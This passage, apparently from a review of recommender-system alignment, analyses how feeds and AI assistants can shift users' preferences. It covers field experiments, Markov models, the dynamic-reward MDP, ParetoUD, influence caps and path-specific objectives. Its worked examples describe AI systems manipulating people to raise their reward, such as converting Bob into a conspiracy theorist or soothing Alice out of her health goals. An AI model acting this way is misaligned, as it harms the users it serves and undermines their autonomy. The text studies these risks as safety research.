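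With all five methods combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Two of the methods had statistically significant effects on their own, one that inserted news and one that moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down. The combined methods had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

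Stray and colleagues believe they captured the long-run effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. This may be true of time spent on an app, but feelings about a political party could take much longer to settle. Participants also saw their usual feeds on their phones, and three of the five methods started late. The last survey received 3,739 responses, down from 16,823 at the start, although those who dropped out didn't differ measurably from those who stayed.

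The experiment measures what happens when a few thousand people get a different feed while everyone else's stays the same. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, creators would adapt. Stray and colleagues expect this adaptation to strengthen the effect, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to be more constructive. Creators might also learn to produce posts that a classifier mistakes for constructive ones.

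### Exposure, behaviour, opinion and preference

A change in what people see doesn't have to change what they do, and neither has to change what they think or want.

| Study | Exposure | Behaviour | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 8 days and 8 weeks of follow-up | At most one boosted video; afterwards more games and anime, fewer books | Night use up 14.75%, then 3.6% to 6.9% | Not measured |
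| Gauthier and colleagues, 7 weeks, algorithm turned on | More conservative posts, fewer from news outlets | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations; more conservative accounts followed | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations to the right; no change in polarisation |
| Stray and colleagues, up to 6 months | More constructive posts or news | Per day: Facebook down 0.37 minutes, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |

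The table has no column for preferences because none of these studies measured them separately. To show that a recommender had changed what people want, an experiment would have to offer both groups the same choices, with the same information, and find that they chose differently. The new follows on X come closest to such evidence, but a person may follow an account simply because she has now heard of it. On the Chinese platform, people watched more of what the app recommended, which could mean that their tastes had changed or that the app had become better at guessing them.

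None of the experiments compared a reinforcement learner with a myopic recommender either. Luo and colleagues describe a system that ranks videos by predicted responses such as viewing time and likes, with no long-run planning. Its feedback loop could increase late-night viewing even without such planning. The live tests of YouTube's REINFORCE system and of *RecoMind* used reinforcement learning, but they measured how much people watched rather than whether the recommender had changed them. Russell's claim that algorithms on real platforms learn to change their users therefore remains untested in the field.

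### What a null result rules out

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports experiments with a YouTube-like service that found only limited effects on polarization. Their main limitation is that the exposure was short. Whether we can infer anything from them about years of use depends on how quickly people change.

Suppose that on the old feed a broad user turns narrow with probability 0.001 per day and a narrow user turns broad with the same probability, so half of all users are narrow. A new feed doubles the daily probability of turning narrow, which would eventually make two thirds of users narrow. An experiment with 2,500 people in each group has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points.

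| Time on the new feed | Narrow share | Difference from the old feed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50.5% | 0.5 points |
| 7 weeks | 52.3% | 2.3 points |
| 6 months | 57.0% | 7.0 points |
| 3 years | 66.0% | 16.0 points |

The experiment would almost certainly miss the effect after ten days and would probably miss it after seven weeks. If it found no difference after ten days, the margin of error would still allow for the new feed raising the daily chance of turning narrow from 0.001 to almost 0.007, which would lead to a long-run narrow share of 87%. It would also allow for the feed preventing anyone from turning narrow, which would lead to a share of 0%. The ten-day result therefore limits how fast people could be changing, but hardly limits the long-run narrow share.

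A null result can't support the claim that a large effect is building up unseen, because a feed with no effect would produce the same result. A University of St.Gallen summary of the X experiment suggests that political identities may need much longer than several weeks to shift. That is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would shift at all.

Effects don't always grow with time, either. On the Chinese platform, the effect on total use had faded after six weeks. In an earlier experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts lower in the feed for ten days, which reduced the gap in feelings between the parties by 2.1 degrees. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 1.5 degrees over several months. The two experiments changed feeds in different ways, so we can't conclude from them that the effect shrinks, but they give no sign that it accumulates.

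Surveying the same people several times would be more informative than a single survey at the end. In the example, the narrow share rises by 4.0 points in the first three months and by 3.0 in the next three. If each quarter's rise stayed at about 76% of the previous one, the total would approach 4.0/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 points, the correct figure. But with 2,500 people in each group, the margin of error is almost as large as the second rise, so a usable forecast would need far more people or a much longer study.

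## Which preferences should count when the system changes them?

Under the always-focused policy, three quarters of users end up narrow. The stationary distribution gives that share but doesn't show whether being narrow is good for them. We can't tell from clicks either, even if we assume they measure how much a person values what she sees. A broad user gives the varied feed 5 and the focused feed 3, while a narrow user gives them 3 and 8. Someone has to decide which scores to use for a person who is broad this month and narrow the next.

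One could judge every session by the broad self's scores, including the sessions in which she is narrow. One could equally use the narrow self's scores throughout, or let whichever self is present judge each session. The long-run averages are:

| Policy | By the broad self's standard | By the narrow self's standard | By whichever self is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always varied | 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
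| Myopic | 4.00 | 5.50 | 6.50 |
| Always focused | 3.00 | 8.00 | 6.75 |
| Reverse of myopic | 4.00 | 5.50 | 3.00 |

Of the four policies, the always-varied policy is the best for the broad self and the worst for the narrow self, and the always-focused policy is the opposite. The myopic policy and its reverse tie on both fixed standards because both show each feed half the time. Fixed standards don't account for the fact that the myopic policy shows people the feed they currently like, while its reverse shows them the one they don't.

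### A model in which the standard changes

To study this problem, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of external states s
- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set of actions a
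- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action can change both the world and the person
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state

An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. A DR-MDP has one for each cognitive state θ, so a person in one state can also score what happens to her in another. The two-state example becomes a small DR-MDP if θ is either "broad" or "narrow" and nothing else in the world changes. It is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by the standard of every self the person could become.

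An ordinary MDP can include the user's interests in its state, as the original two-state example did, but it gives each session only one score, based on her interests at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these scores real-time reward. They argue that reinforcement-learning recommenders maximise it by default, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Real-time reward is therefore the objective under which user tampering can increase a recommender's reward.

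The hard part of using a DR-MDP is deciding how to score a person's whole history, not computation. Once someone has chosen a score, the DR-MDP can always be rewritten as an ordinary MDP whose state includes that history.

### Bob, Diana and the same numbers

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and stopping turns him back. Bob as he is now gives 10 points to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give −100 and 100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

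| Policy | By Bob as he is now | By Bob as a conspiracy theorist | By Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

A system that maximises real-time reward will convert Bob into a conspiracy theorist if there are enough steps, because the first step scores −100 but every later one scores 100. Over two steps, converting him totals 0, against 20 for not converting him. Over three, it totals 100 against 30. If Bob's preferences after the conversion are used to score every step, converting him scores higher even when there is only one step, because as a conspiracy theorist he gives that step 100.

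Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same scores and transitions as Bob.

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. An objective that depends only on the scores and transition probabilities can't do both. A designer could add whatever distinguishes the two cases to the model, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and it is hard to see how the designer could anticipate every such distinction. Diana's case isn't clear-cut, because she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

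### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts. The table applies each to the two-state example over a long horizon, with the always-varied policy representing inaction.

| Objective | Who judges each session | Policy it selects | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at the time | Always focused | Moving people to wherever their scores are highest |
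| Final reward | The self at the end | Always focused | Any influence that wins over the final self |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Always varied for a user who starts broad, always focused for one who starts narrow | Locking in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would probably have had without the system | Always varied, by 4.5 to 4.25 | No improvement on how she would have changed anyway |
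| Constrained real-time reward | The present self, if the policy leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Always varied | Doing almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one session at a time | Myopic | Influence that pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen in advance | Always varied or always focused, depending on the choice | Choosing the wrong self |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Always varied | Doing almost nothing |

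A system that judges outcomes by a user's initial preferences can still have reason to change her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into a poet's life and keeps encouraging him even though he then hates it, scoring −10 at every step. The initial standard can also trap people. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and would convert him again if he drifted away. Asking him periodically for his current preferences might not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

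Myopic reward fails differently, by favoring clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A recommender with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait, and this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if every self would prefer it to inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. The broad self gives the always-varied policy her top score of 5 in every session, so showing even one focused feed violates the condition. In four of the paper's five examples, ParetoUD also selects the default. In the fifth, it allows an assistant to make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, a case the researchers call hard to assess.

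The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious. Their examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of which preferences count.

### Adding up the scores of different selves

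One argument for real-time reward is that the total is higher if the narrow self really values the focused feed at 8. This argument assumes that scores can be added over time and that a point from one self counts the same as a point from another. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

The ranking of policies in the two-state example depends on the second assumption. Suppose narrow users click more freely, so each of their clicks represents half as much value as a broad user's. The always-focused policy then averages 3.75 and the always-varied policy about 4.1, which reverses their order. The myopic policy beats both, at 4.5. A click log can't show the right ratio between these values, because it records how often a user clicks in each state but not how much she values each click.

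Another difficulty is that people who supply their own scores can exaggerate them. If Bob knew that the system would add up the scores of all his selves, he could protect himself by giving conspiracy theories −10,000 instead of −100. But the conspiracy theorist he might become could raise his scores in response. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the escalation would never end.

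### When behaviour and judgement conflict

Two kinds of change help test the more practical answers. In one, a listener who disliked difficult music comes to like it after hearing enough of it in her feed. In the other, a viewer who used to watch videos for half an hour a night now watches for three hours and wishes he didn't. Most people would welcome the listener's new taste and regret the viewer's new habit.

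Platforms usually infer what people want from what they do, an approach economists call revealed preference. By this standard, the viewer's three hours are a great success. The listener's early skips count against the music, so a myopic recommender would stop playing it. A recommender that gives more weight to future engagement would keep playing it if it predicted enough listening later, but it would also encourage the viewer's habit if that led to more viewing.

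Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The host means well, so the problem can arise even when a platform doesn't put profit before its users' interests.

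Their model splits the user into an impulsive system 1 and a considered system 2. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q and has otherwise had enough for the session. But with probability p the item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. In the basic version, the average length of a session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term counts the items she wanted, and the second counts those she watched after she no longer wanted more. Suppose each wanted item is worth 1.5 to her, the later ones are worth nothing, and every item takes time that she values at 1.

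| Feed | Items she wanted | Items watched on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More tempting (p = 0.7) | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| More worthwhile (q = 0.84) | 6.25 | 1 | 7.25 | 2.1 |

Both changes lengthen sessions by a little over a fifth, but one nearly eliminates the benefit and the other increases it. If the platform makes the feed slightly more tempting still, with p at 0.72, the expected benefit becomes negative. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, so the user then quits. A platform that measured only session length would see it rise steadily until users quit.

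Kleinberg and colleagues take system 2's preferences to be the person's actual ones. This gives the right answer about the viewer as long as he wishes he watched less. It also works for a listener who already wanted to learn to appreciate difficult music but kept choosing easier music. If she had never thought about learning to appreciate it, her considered judgement would offer no guidance.

Considered judgement can also change. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her later satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. Her impulses and judgement now agree, so testing for conflict between them would reveal no problem.

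### Can users correct the algorithm themselves?

If a user's behaviour misrepresents her interests, she could behave differently to teach the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies when this is worthwhile. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers what kind of user she is from whether she engages.

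Suppose that a tempting item is worth 4 to the user and a better but less absorbing one is worth 5. If other people's behaviour has made the tempting item the algorithm's firm default, she has to refuse it to reveal her interests, giving up 4 now to gain 1 in each later interaction. This pays only if her horizon is longer than

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

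which is five interactions here. A less patient user engages with whatever the algorithm offers. The closer the two items are in value, the more patience she needs.

A button for showing disinterest helps, even if using it carries a penalty for the user. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the tempting item holds her attention twice as long as the better one. In Shirali's model, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because she can signal her interests without refusing the tempting item every time.

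The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that their interests stay fixed during a session. It therefore applies to the viewer who wants to stop, but not to Alice, who no longer wants to resist. The listener couldn't use the button well either, because at first she would press it for music she would later love.

### What would she have wanted without the system?

One way to avoid choosing between selves is to use the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This rules out the viewer's habit unless he would have acquired it anyway, for example from television. It also rules out the listener's new taste, which wouldn't have developed without the system.

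It also requires a definition of leaving someone alone, which is awkward for a recommender because it has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranks by upvotes would probably show it, and they concede that this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice can determine the result: in the two-state example, natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all select whichever policy counts as inaction, whether that is the always-varied or the always-focused one. Designers have to choose a baseline before they can estimate it by simulation and penalise departures from it.

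*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests that the baseline should depend on the setting. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would do. If the baseline is what a good music teacher would do, the listener's new taste is no longer a departure from it. But choosing a teacher already assumes that learning to like the music is good.

They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If a viewer was already watching compulsively before using the recommender, helping him stop counts as interference under this baseline.

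### Limits on how much a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often harmless, and propose limiting its size and speed. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. That distance must not exceed a fixed cap, and its sum over all steps must stay within an influence budget.

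In the two-state example, we can measure the distance by the difference in the narrow share. The population starts 25% narrow, and the always-varied policy would keep it there. Under the myopic policy, the difference is 5 percentage points after one session and 9 after two, and it approaches 25. Under the always-focused policy, it is 20 points after one session and 32 after two, and it approaches 50. A cap of 30 points would therefore allow the myopic policy and rule out the always-focused one.

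The budget works less well for lasting changes, because it counts the same difference again at every step. Even the myopic policy would exceed a budget of 500 points in the 24th session. If the listener keeps her taste for 1,000 days and the viewer gives up his habit after 50, her change uses up 20 times as much of the budget as an equally large change in him.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on speed, but their formula limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment. A system could use up the whole cap in one session, while a change that built up over ten years would eventually exceed it. A speed limit would instead cap how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

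Comparing expected preferences can also hide large changes. Suppose a person's political position is a number between −1 and 1, and she would stay at 0 without the feed. If the feed pushes her to −1 or 1 with equal probability, her expected position is still 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero.

Even a well-designed limit would measure only how much people change, so it could not distinguish changes that are good for them from changes that are bad. It could protect users from the largest mistakes while designers are unsure which changes are welcome, but it would also slow down the good ones. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it does not specify the distance measure, the baseline, the cap or the budget.

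### Endorsement on reflection

Kanwal and Tran add a condition that does concern whether the change is welcome. Looking back at the end of the period, the person shouldn't clearly prefer that things had gone differently. The listener is glad she kept hearing the music, and the viewer regrets how he spent his evenings, so this condition distinguishes the two cases better than the other answers do.

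The result depends on when somebody asks the user. After two weeks, the listener may still regret the time she spent on unpleasant music, and the viewer may not yet mind his new habit. The result also depends on the user's final self, which the system helped create. Alice would endorse what her assistant did, and Bob, by then a conspiracy theorist, would also endorse how he was changed.

This can go badly wrong, as the two-state example shows. After a long period of the always-varied policy, 75% of users are broad and prefer the varied feed, while after an equally long period of the always-focused policy, 75% are narrow and prefer the focused feed. A survey would therefore find three quarters of users in favour of whichever policy the platform had chosen.

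For this reason, endorsement is only one of several conditions in the proposal. Another forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs a person's preferences depend on. That would protect Bob, if the conspiracy theories are false, without preventing the trainer from nudging Diana. A further condition limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and her longer-term commitments, which would count against the viewer's habit. However, a system could also reduce that conflict by weakening the commitment, as Alice's assistant did.

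Neither condition helps to choose between the varied and focused feeds. The two-state example doesn't imply that either feed misleads anyone, and a user with narrow interests may be entirely content with them.

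## Can a recommender be designed for an acceptable long-run outcome?

Suppose a platform wants at most half of its users to end up narrow. It can write this limit into the optimisation instead of trying out policies one by one, because the long-run narrow share and the long-run click rate are both simple sums over the occupancy measure.

### A cap on the narrow share

Write x(s, a) for the long-run share of sessions in which the user is in state s and sees feed a. The states are broad (B) and narrow (N), and the feeds are varied (V) and focused (F). The average number of clicks per session is then

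5 · x(B, V) + 3 · x(B, F) + 3 · x(N, V) + 8 · x(N, F)

The platform picks the four shares that make this sum as large as possible, under these conditions:

- No share is negative, and they add up to 1.
- As many users turn narrow as turn broad: 0.1 · x(B, V) + 0.3 · x(B, F) = 0.3 · x(N, V) + 0.1 · x(N, F).
- The narrow share, x(N, V) + x(N, F), doesn't exceed the cap.

The balance between users turning narrow and users turning broad is another form of the stationarity condition d = dP. Since every line is linear in the four shares, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The policy's probability of showing feed a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total share of state s.

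| Cap on the narrow share | Clicks per session | Feed for broad users | Feed for narrow users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.75 | Focused | Focused |
| 60% | 6.60 | Focused in 25% of sessions | Focused |
| 50% | 6.50 | Varied | Focused |
| 40% | 5.70 | Varied | Varied in 25% of sessions |
| 30% | 4.90 | Varied | Varied in 67% of sessions |
| 25% | 4.50 | Varied | Varied |

Cutting the narrow share from 75% to 50% lowers clicks by only 0.25 per session, but cutting it another ten points lowers them by a further 0.8. The platform can reach 50% by no longer showing broad users a feed they don't much like, but to go lower it has to withhold from narrow users the feed they click on most. No policy can meet a cap below 25%, because even the always-varied policy leaves a quarter of users narrow.

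*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of possible occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. In this example it is a quadrilateral with one of the four deterministic policies at each corner. A cap removes part of the shape, so the best remaining point can lie between two corners, where the policy must randomise. According to *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020), the linear programme finds the best policy of any kind, including policies that use a user's whole history, if the transition probabilities are known and the chain is a unichain under every policy.

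Many designers would rather subtract a penalty from the reward for each narrow session. This is easier to add to an existing learning algorithm, but it gives less control. If the penalty is below 1 click, the always-focused policy remains best. Between 1 and 8 clicks, the myopic policy is best and half of users are narrow. Above 8, the always-varied policy is best and the share drops to 25%. No penalty makes 40% the only optimal share, because at exactly 8 clicks every share from 25% to 50% is equally good.

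The unichain condition also matters for individuals. If some states were absorbing, a platform could meet a 40% cap by leaving the same 40% of people permanently narrow. The cap also applies only in the long run. A population that is 75% narrow when the 40% policy starts is still 42% narrow after ten sessions. If users changed state a tenth as often, reaching 42% would take 113 sessions.

The harder problem is that the platform has to know how users respond to each feed and which users are narrow. If a focused feed actually lets narrow users become broad with probability 0.05, not 0.1, the policy designed for a 40% narrow share would produce 47%. If the platform can't tell who is narrow and gives everyone the same chance of a focused feed, the best it can do under a 40% cap is to show everyone the varied feed, which gets 4.5 clicks instead of 5.7.

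### Starting from the target

*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) applies the same idea to lending. The state is a borrower's credit score, the action is to grant or refuse a loan, and repaying a loan tends to raise the score. Rateike, Valera and Forré search for a lending rule whose stationary distribution meets a chosen fairness standard. They also require the chain to be ergodic and free of fixed cycles, so that the population approaches that distribution from any starting point.

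The researchers tested the method on the credit scores of white and African American borrowers, grouped into four bands. The data were a snapshot, so they had to assume how scores respond to loans. The bank in their main example maximises profit while giving creditworthy people in both groups nearly the same chance of a loan. The simulation settled at the same distribution from all ten random starting populations. Lending rules retrained at every step fluctuated much more, and the fair version of those rules achieved equality by lending to everyone.

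Another simulated lender tried to raise the whole population's ability to repay without losing money. Its rule was fairer than the profit-making one for about 40 steps, then became highly unfair, so an early comparison would have been misleading about long-run fairness.

Rateike and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known and stay fixed at least until the population has nearly settled. This assumption is more plausible for a credit bureau with written rules than for a feed whose creators adapt every month. They see some value even in a failed search, because if no fixed policy can reach a target, that is a reason to reconsider it. A 25% floor on the narrow share is one such target.

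A platform can also aim for a particular mix of users in its audience. In the example from De Pasquale and colleagues where Group 1 gradually disappears, giving both groups the same chance of a recommendation would stop the expected decline. To restore a group that has already shrunk, the platform would have to favour it for a while and lose some immediate engagement.

### Estimating the shift before launch

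Real platforms don't observe people's preferences or how each feed changes them. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on induced preference shifts proposes estimating both from logs before a new policy goes live.

They train a neural network on records of what each user saw and what she picked. The network outputs probabilities for her current preferences, and a separate formula called the choice model converts these into the chance of picking each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until those chances fit the picks in the logs. Nobody has to specify how preferences change, because the network learns this from the way picks depend on earlier feeds and picks. Designers do have to specify the choice model. In the paper, the chance of picking an item is proportional to

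share of the feed × exp(β · match)

where the match is how well the item fits her preferences, and β is how consistently she picks what she likes.

The researchers forecast the effect of a new policy by running simulations. At each step, the policy chooses a feed for a simulated user, and the researchers draw her pick from the network's probabilities and add the feed and the pick to her history. They average many runs to estimate what users would want after each step.

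They then compare the forecast with two baselines that they consider relatively safe. The first is no change from the user's initial preferences. The second is "natural preference shifts", meaning how her preferences would change if she could see and take in all the content there is. Nobody can do that, so the researchers instead use the preference shifts of a user whose recommender picks content at random.

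For every item that the user picks under the new policy, they calculate

value to her as she is now − value to her as she would have been

and add up the results. If we treat clicks as values, a narrow user with a focused feed gives it 8 and her broad self would have given it 3, so the session adds 5. This isn't a distance in the strict sense. It can be negative, and it ignores any change in preferences that leaves the value of the picked items the same.

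The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple of each difference. Carroll and colleagues set both multiples to one third, which makes the objective the average of the same items' scores under the user's present, initial and natural preferences.

A random recommender isn't necessarily a neutral baseline. In the two-state example, choosing each feed by coin toss leaves 50% of users narrow, twice as many as the always-varied policy. With this baseline, the three scores for a user who starts broad average 5.08 under both the myopic and the always-focused policy, and 4.5 under the always-varied one, so the penalty gives no reason to avoid the policy that narrows people most. With the always-varied feed as the baseline, the myopic policy would win by 4.96 to 4.67.

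### What the simulation showed

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, measured in degrees. The preferences start near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopt preferences that their expected future feeds would satisfy more easily, a rule adapted from an economic model. Their choices are more consistent near 80 degrees and most consistent near 270, so a recommender can get the most engagement from users near 270. With random recommendations, preferences drift mostly towards 80.

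The reinforcement learner, with a discount factor of 0.99, drove users towards 270 degrees. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly. These are the total scores when the researchers trained each policy directly on the simulated users:

| Judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learner | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
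| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the reinforcement learner did 35% worse than the myopic policy, which did 40% worse than the penalised reinforcement learner. But the penalised learner was trained on that sum, so its lead mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. Its engagement was 30% lower than the ordinary reinforcement learner's, which the researchers call a slight loss, though a platform might disagree. The change in the rows for initial and natural preferences is more persuasive. The ordinary learner's scores there are negative, which means users ended up consuming things that their earlier selves would, on balance, have disliked.

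A platform couldn't train on real users' hidden preferences, so the researchers repeated the test with the learned model. They gave it 10,000 records of ten steps each, holding back a quarter for checking. The penalised learner trained inside this model scored 15.52 when tested on the simulated users themselves, almost as high as before.

The model was less reliable for the unpenalised learner, the policy that most needed checking. It predicted a total of 7.17 for the learner trained inside it, more than double the true figure of 3.36, though it still ranked the penalised policy higher. Half of the training records came from a policy that showed the full range of content 80% of the time, and the other half came from feeds chosen at random. Neither resembles a recommender that steers people in one direction, which may be why the model underestimated the damage.

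The researchers also gave the network a choice model with the wrong values of β. Its preference estimates stayed close to the best possible, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted users' picks less accurately, which a platform could notice from its own data. This check can miss errors, because different preferences can lead to the same picks. That caused no problems in the simulation, but the circle has only two dimensions, and the researchers knew roughly what form preferences would take.

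Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring change without inferring hidden preferences. A platform would offer people the same fixed set of choices under different policies and compare what they pick. This avoids some of the guesswork, but the platform would learn only about the choices it offers. Carroll and colleagues considered predicting behaviour alone but decided against it because it would discard the separate estimate of what people prefer.

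As in the other simulations of user tampering, the researchers designed this one so that shifting users would increase the learner's reward. The results are evidence that the penalty can restrain such a learner, but they don't indicate how often real platforms would need it.

### Taking away the incentive

A simpler remedy is to make the recommender myopic. But half of users in the two-state example still end up narrow, and the myopic recommender also shifted users in the circle simulation. A myopic recommender also misses any benefits that planning further ahead could bring, such as avoiding clickbait or helping someone form a listening habit. And if a company repeatedly copies whichever version has the best recent figures, that selection can restore the incentive to shift users, as Krueger and colleagues found.

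*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive without shortening the horizon. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning the system shouldn't use it as a means to an end. The system then earns reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

In the smallest example, a person is standing on a short path. The agent can take a long path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and then use the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person. The path-specific learner treats the person's position as delicate, so it calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path after being pushed. Pushing then has no advantage, and the agent takes the long path. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent uses the short path, so it still responds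 to the delicate state but has no incentive to change it.

For a recommender, the delicate part would be users' preferences. In the two-state example, the learner would count later clicks as if a user's interests had developed independently of its recommendations. By that count, showing a broad user a focused feed loses 2 clicks and gains none later, however much weight the learner gives to later clicks. The learner therefore follows the myopic policy, under which half of users are narrow. Path-specific objectives remove user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, but not the side effects of giving people what they already click on.

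Unlike a short horizon, this approach still lets the recommender plan through other channels. It could learn, for example, that an easier-to-use feed brings people back next month. But the approach needs a causal graph that separates the permitted channels from the delicate ones, which is hard to do for a person. When an online shop shows customers more of its range and they come back for things they hadn't known it sold, somebody has to decide whether they gained new information or a new desire. If the graph leaves out a route by which recommendations affect preferences, the learner can still exploit it.

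The barging test also had a practical flaw. A variant of the learner that sometimes acted at random occasionally barged by accident and then used the cleared path. A recommender that experiments with feeds could likewise narrow a user's interests by chance and then serve her content that fits those narrower interests.

### Randomness and diversity

A platform can show people a wider range of items without modelling their minds, but it has to target the right users. Suppose it follows the myopic policy but shows the opposite feed in a quarter of all sessions. Users then switch more often both from narrow to broad and from broad to narrow, so the narrow share stays at exactly 50%, while clicks fall from 6.5 to 5.63. If the platform instead shows the opposite feed only to narrow users, in a quarter of their sessions, the narrow share drops to 40% and clicks fall slightly less.

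De Pasquale and colleagues simulate 100 users whose opinions lie between 0 and 1 and move towards whatever they see. The recommender usually shows each user content at the extreme nearer to her opinion, but with probability ε it picks content at random from the whole range. Raising ε reduces both polarisation and engagement. The effect on opinions can be modest. A user whose opinion stays above 0.5 ends up at 1 − ε/2 on average, so with ε at 20% she settles around 0.9 instead of 1.

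One recommendation is to set a minimum exposure to each viewpoint and then choose the most relevant ranking that satisfies it. The recommender can look for an article with an unfamiliar viewpoint on a subject the reader already follows, which random selection would rarely find. The minimum doesn't have to hold in every session. A simple controller can keep a running total of the exposure each group of items has received and raise the scores of items in groups that have fallen behind schedule. Most political coverage, for example, can then appear on days when people want to read it.

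Such minimums can also preserve the supply of content. In another of their examples, two groups of 100 users like a mainstream creator, and a group of 10 likes a niche one. Creators tend to leave if they appear in less than 10% of recommendations. A recommender that shows everyone their favourite gives the niche creator under 5% of recommendations, so the creator leaves. The relevance of the small group's best available option then falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

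Bringing the niche creator up to 10% would reduce immediate relevance by only about 3%, because some other users also like that creator's work moderately well. Guaranteeing 10% to every creator would reduce it by about 13%, because the example includes a third creator whom hardly anyone likes. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore also consider a minimum that depends on how relevant each creator is to users. This keeps the niche creator and drops the unpopular one, although they note that the unpopular one might be the only source of some viewpoint.

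Diverse feeds may do little if people mostly hear from like-minded friends. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users who influence one another and creators who drift towards their audiences. Its recommender takes into account people up to d steps away in the user's social network. A larger d produces fewer clusters of opinion but lower satisfaction. The paper defines satisfaction as closeness between a user's opinion and the content she gets, so the model leaves out users who enjoy having their views challenged.

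Changing the mix of a feed is the remedy so far with the best evidence from real users. The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues reduced polarisation slightly and had small effects on time spent. It tested selected changes to the ranking and didn't aim for a particular long-run distribution.

### Suggested breaks

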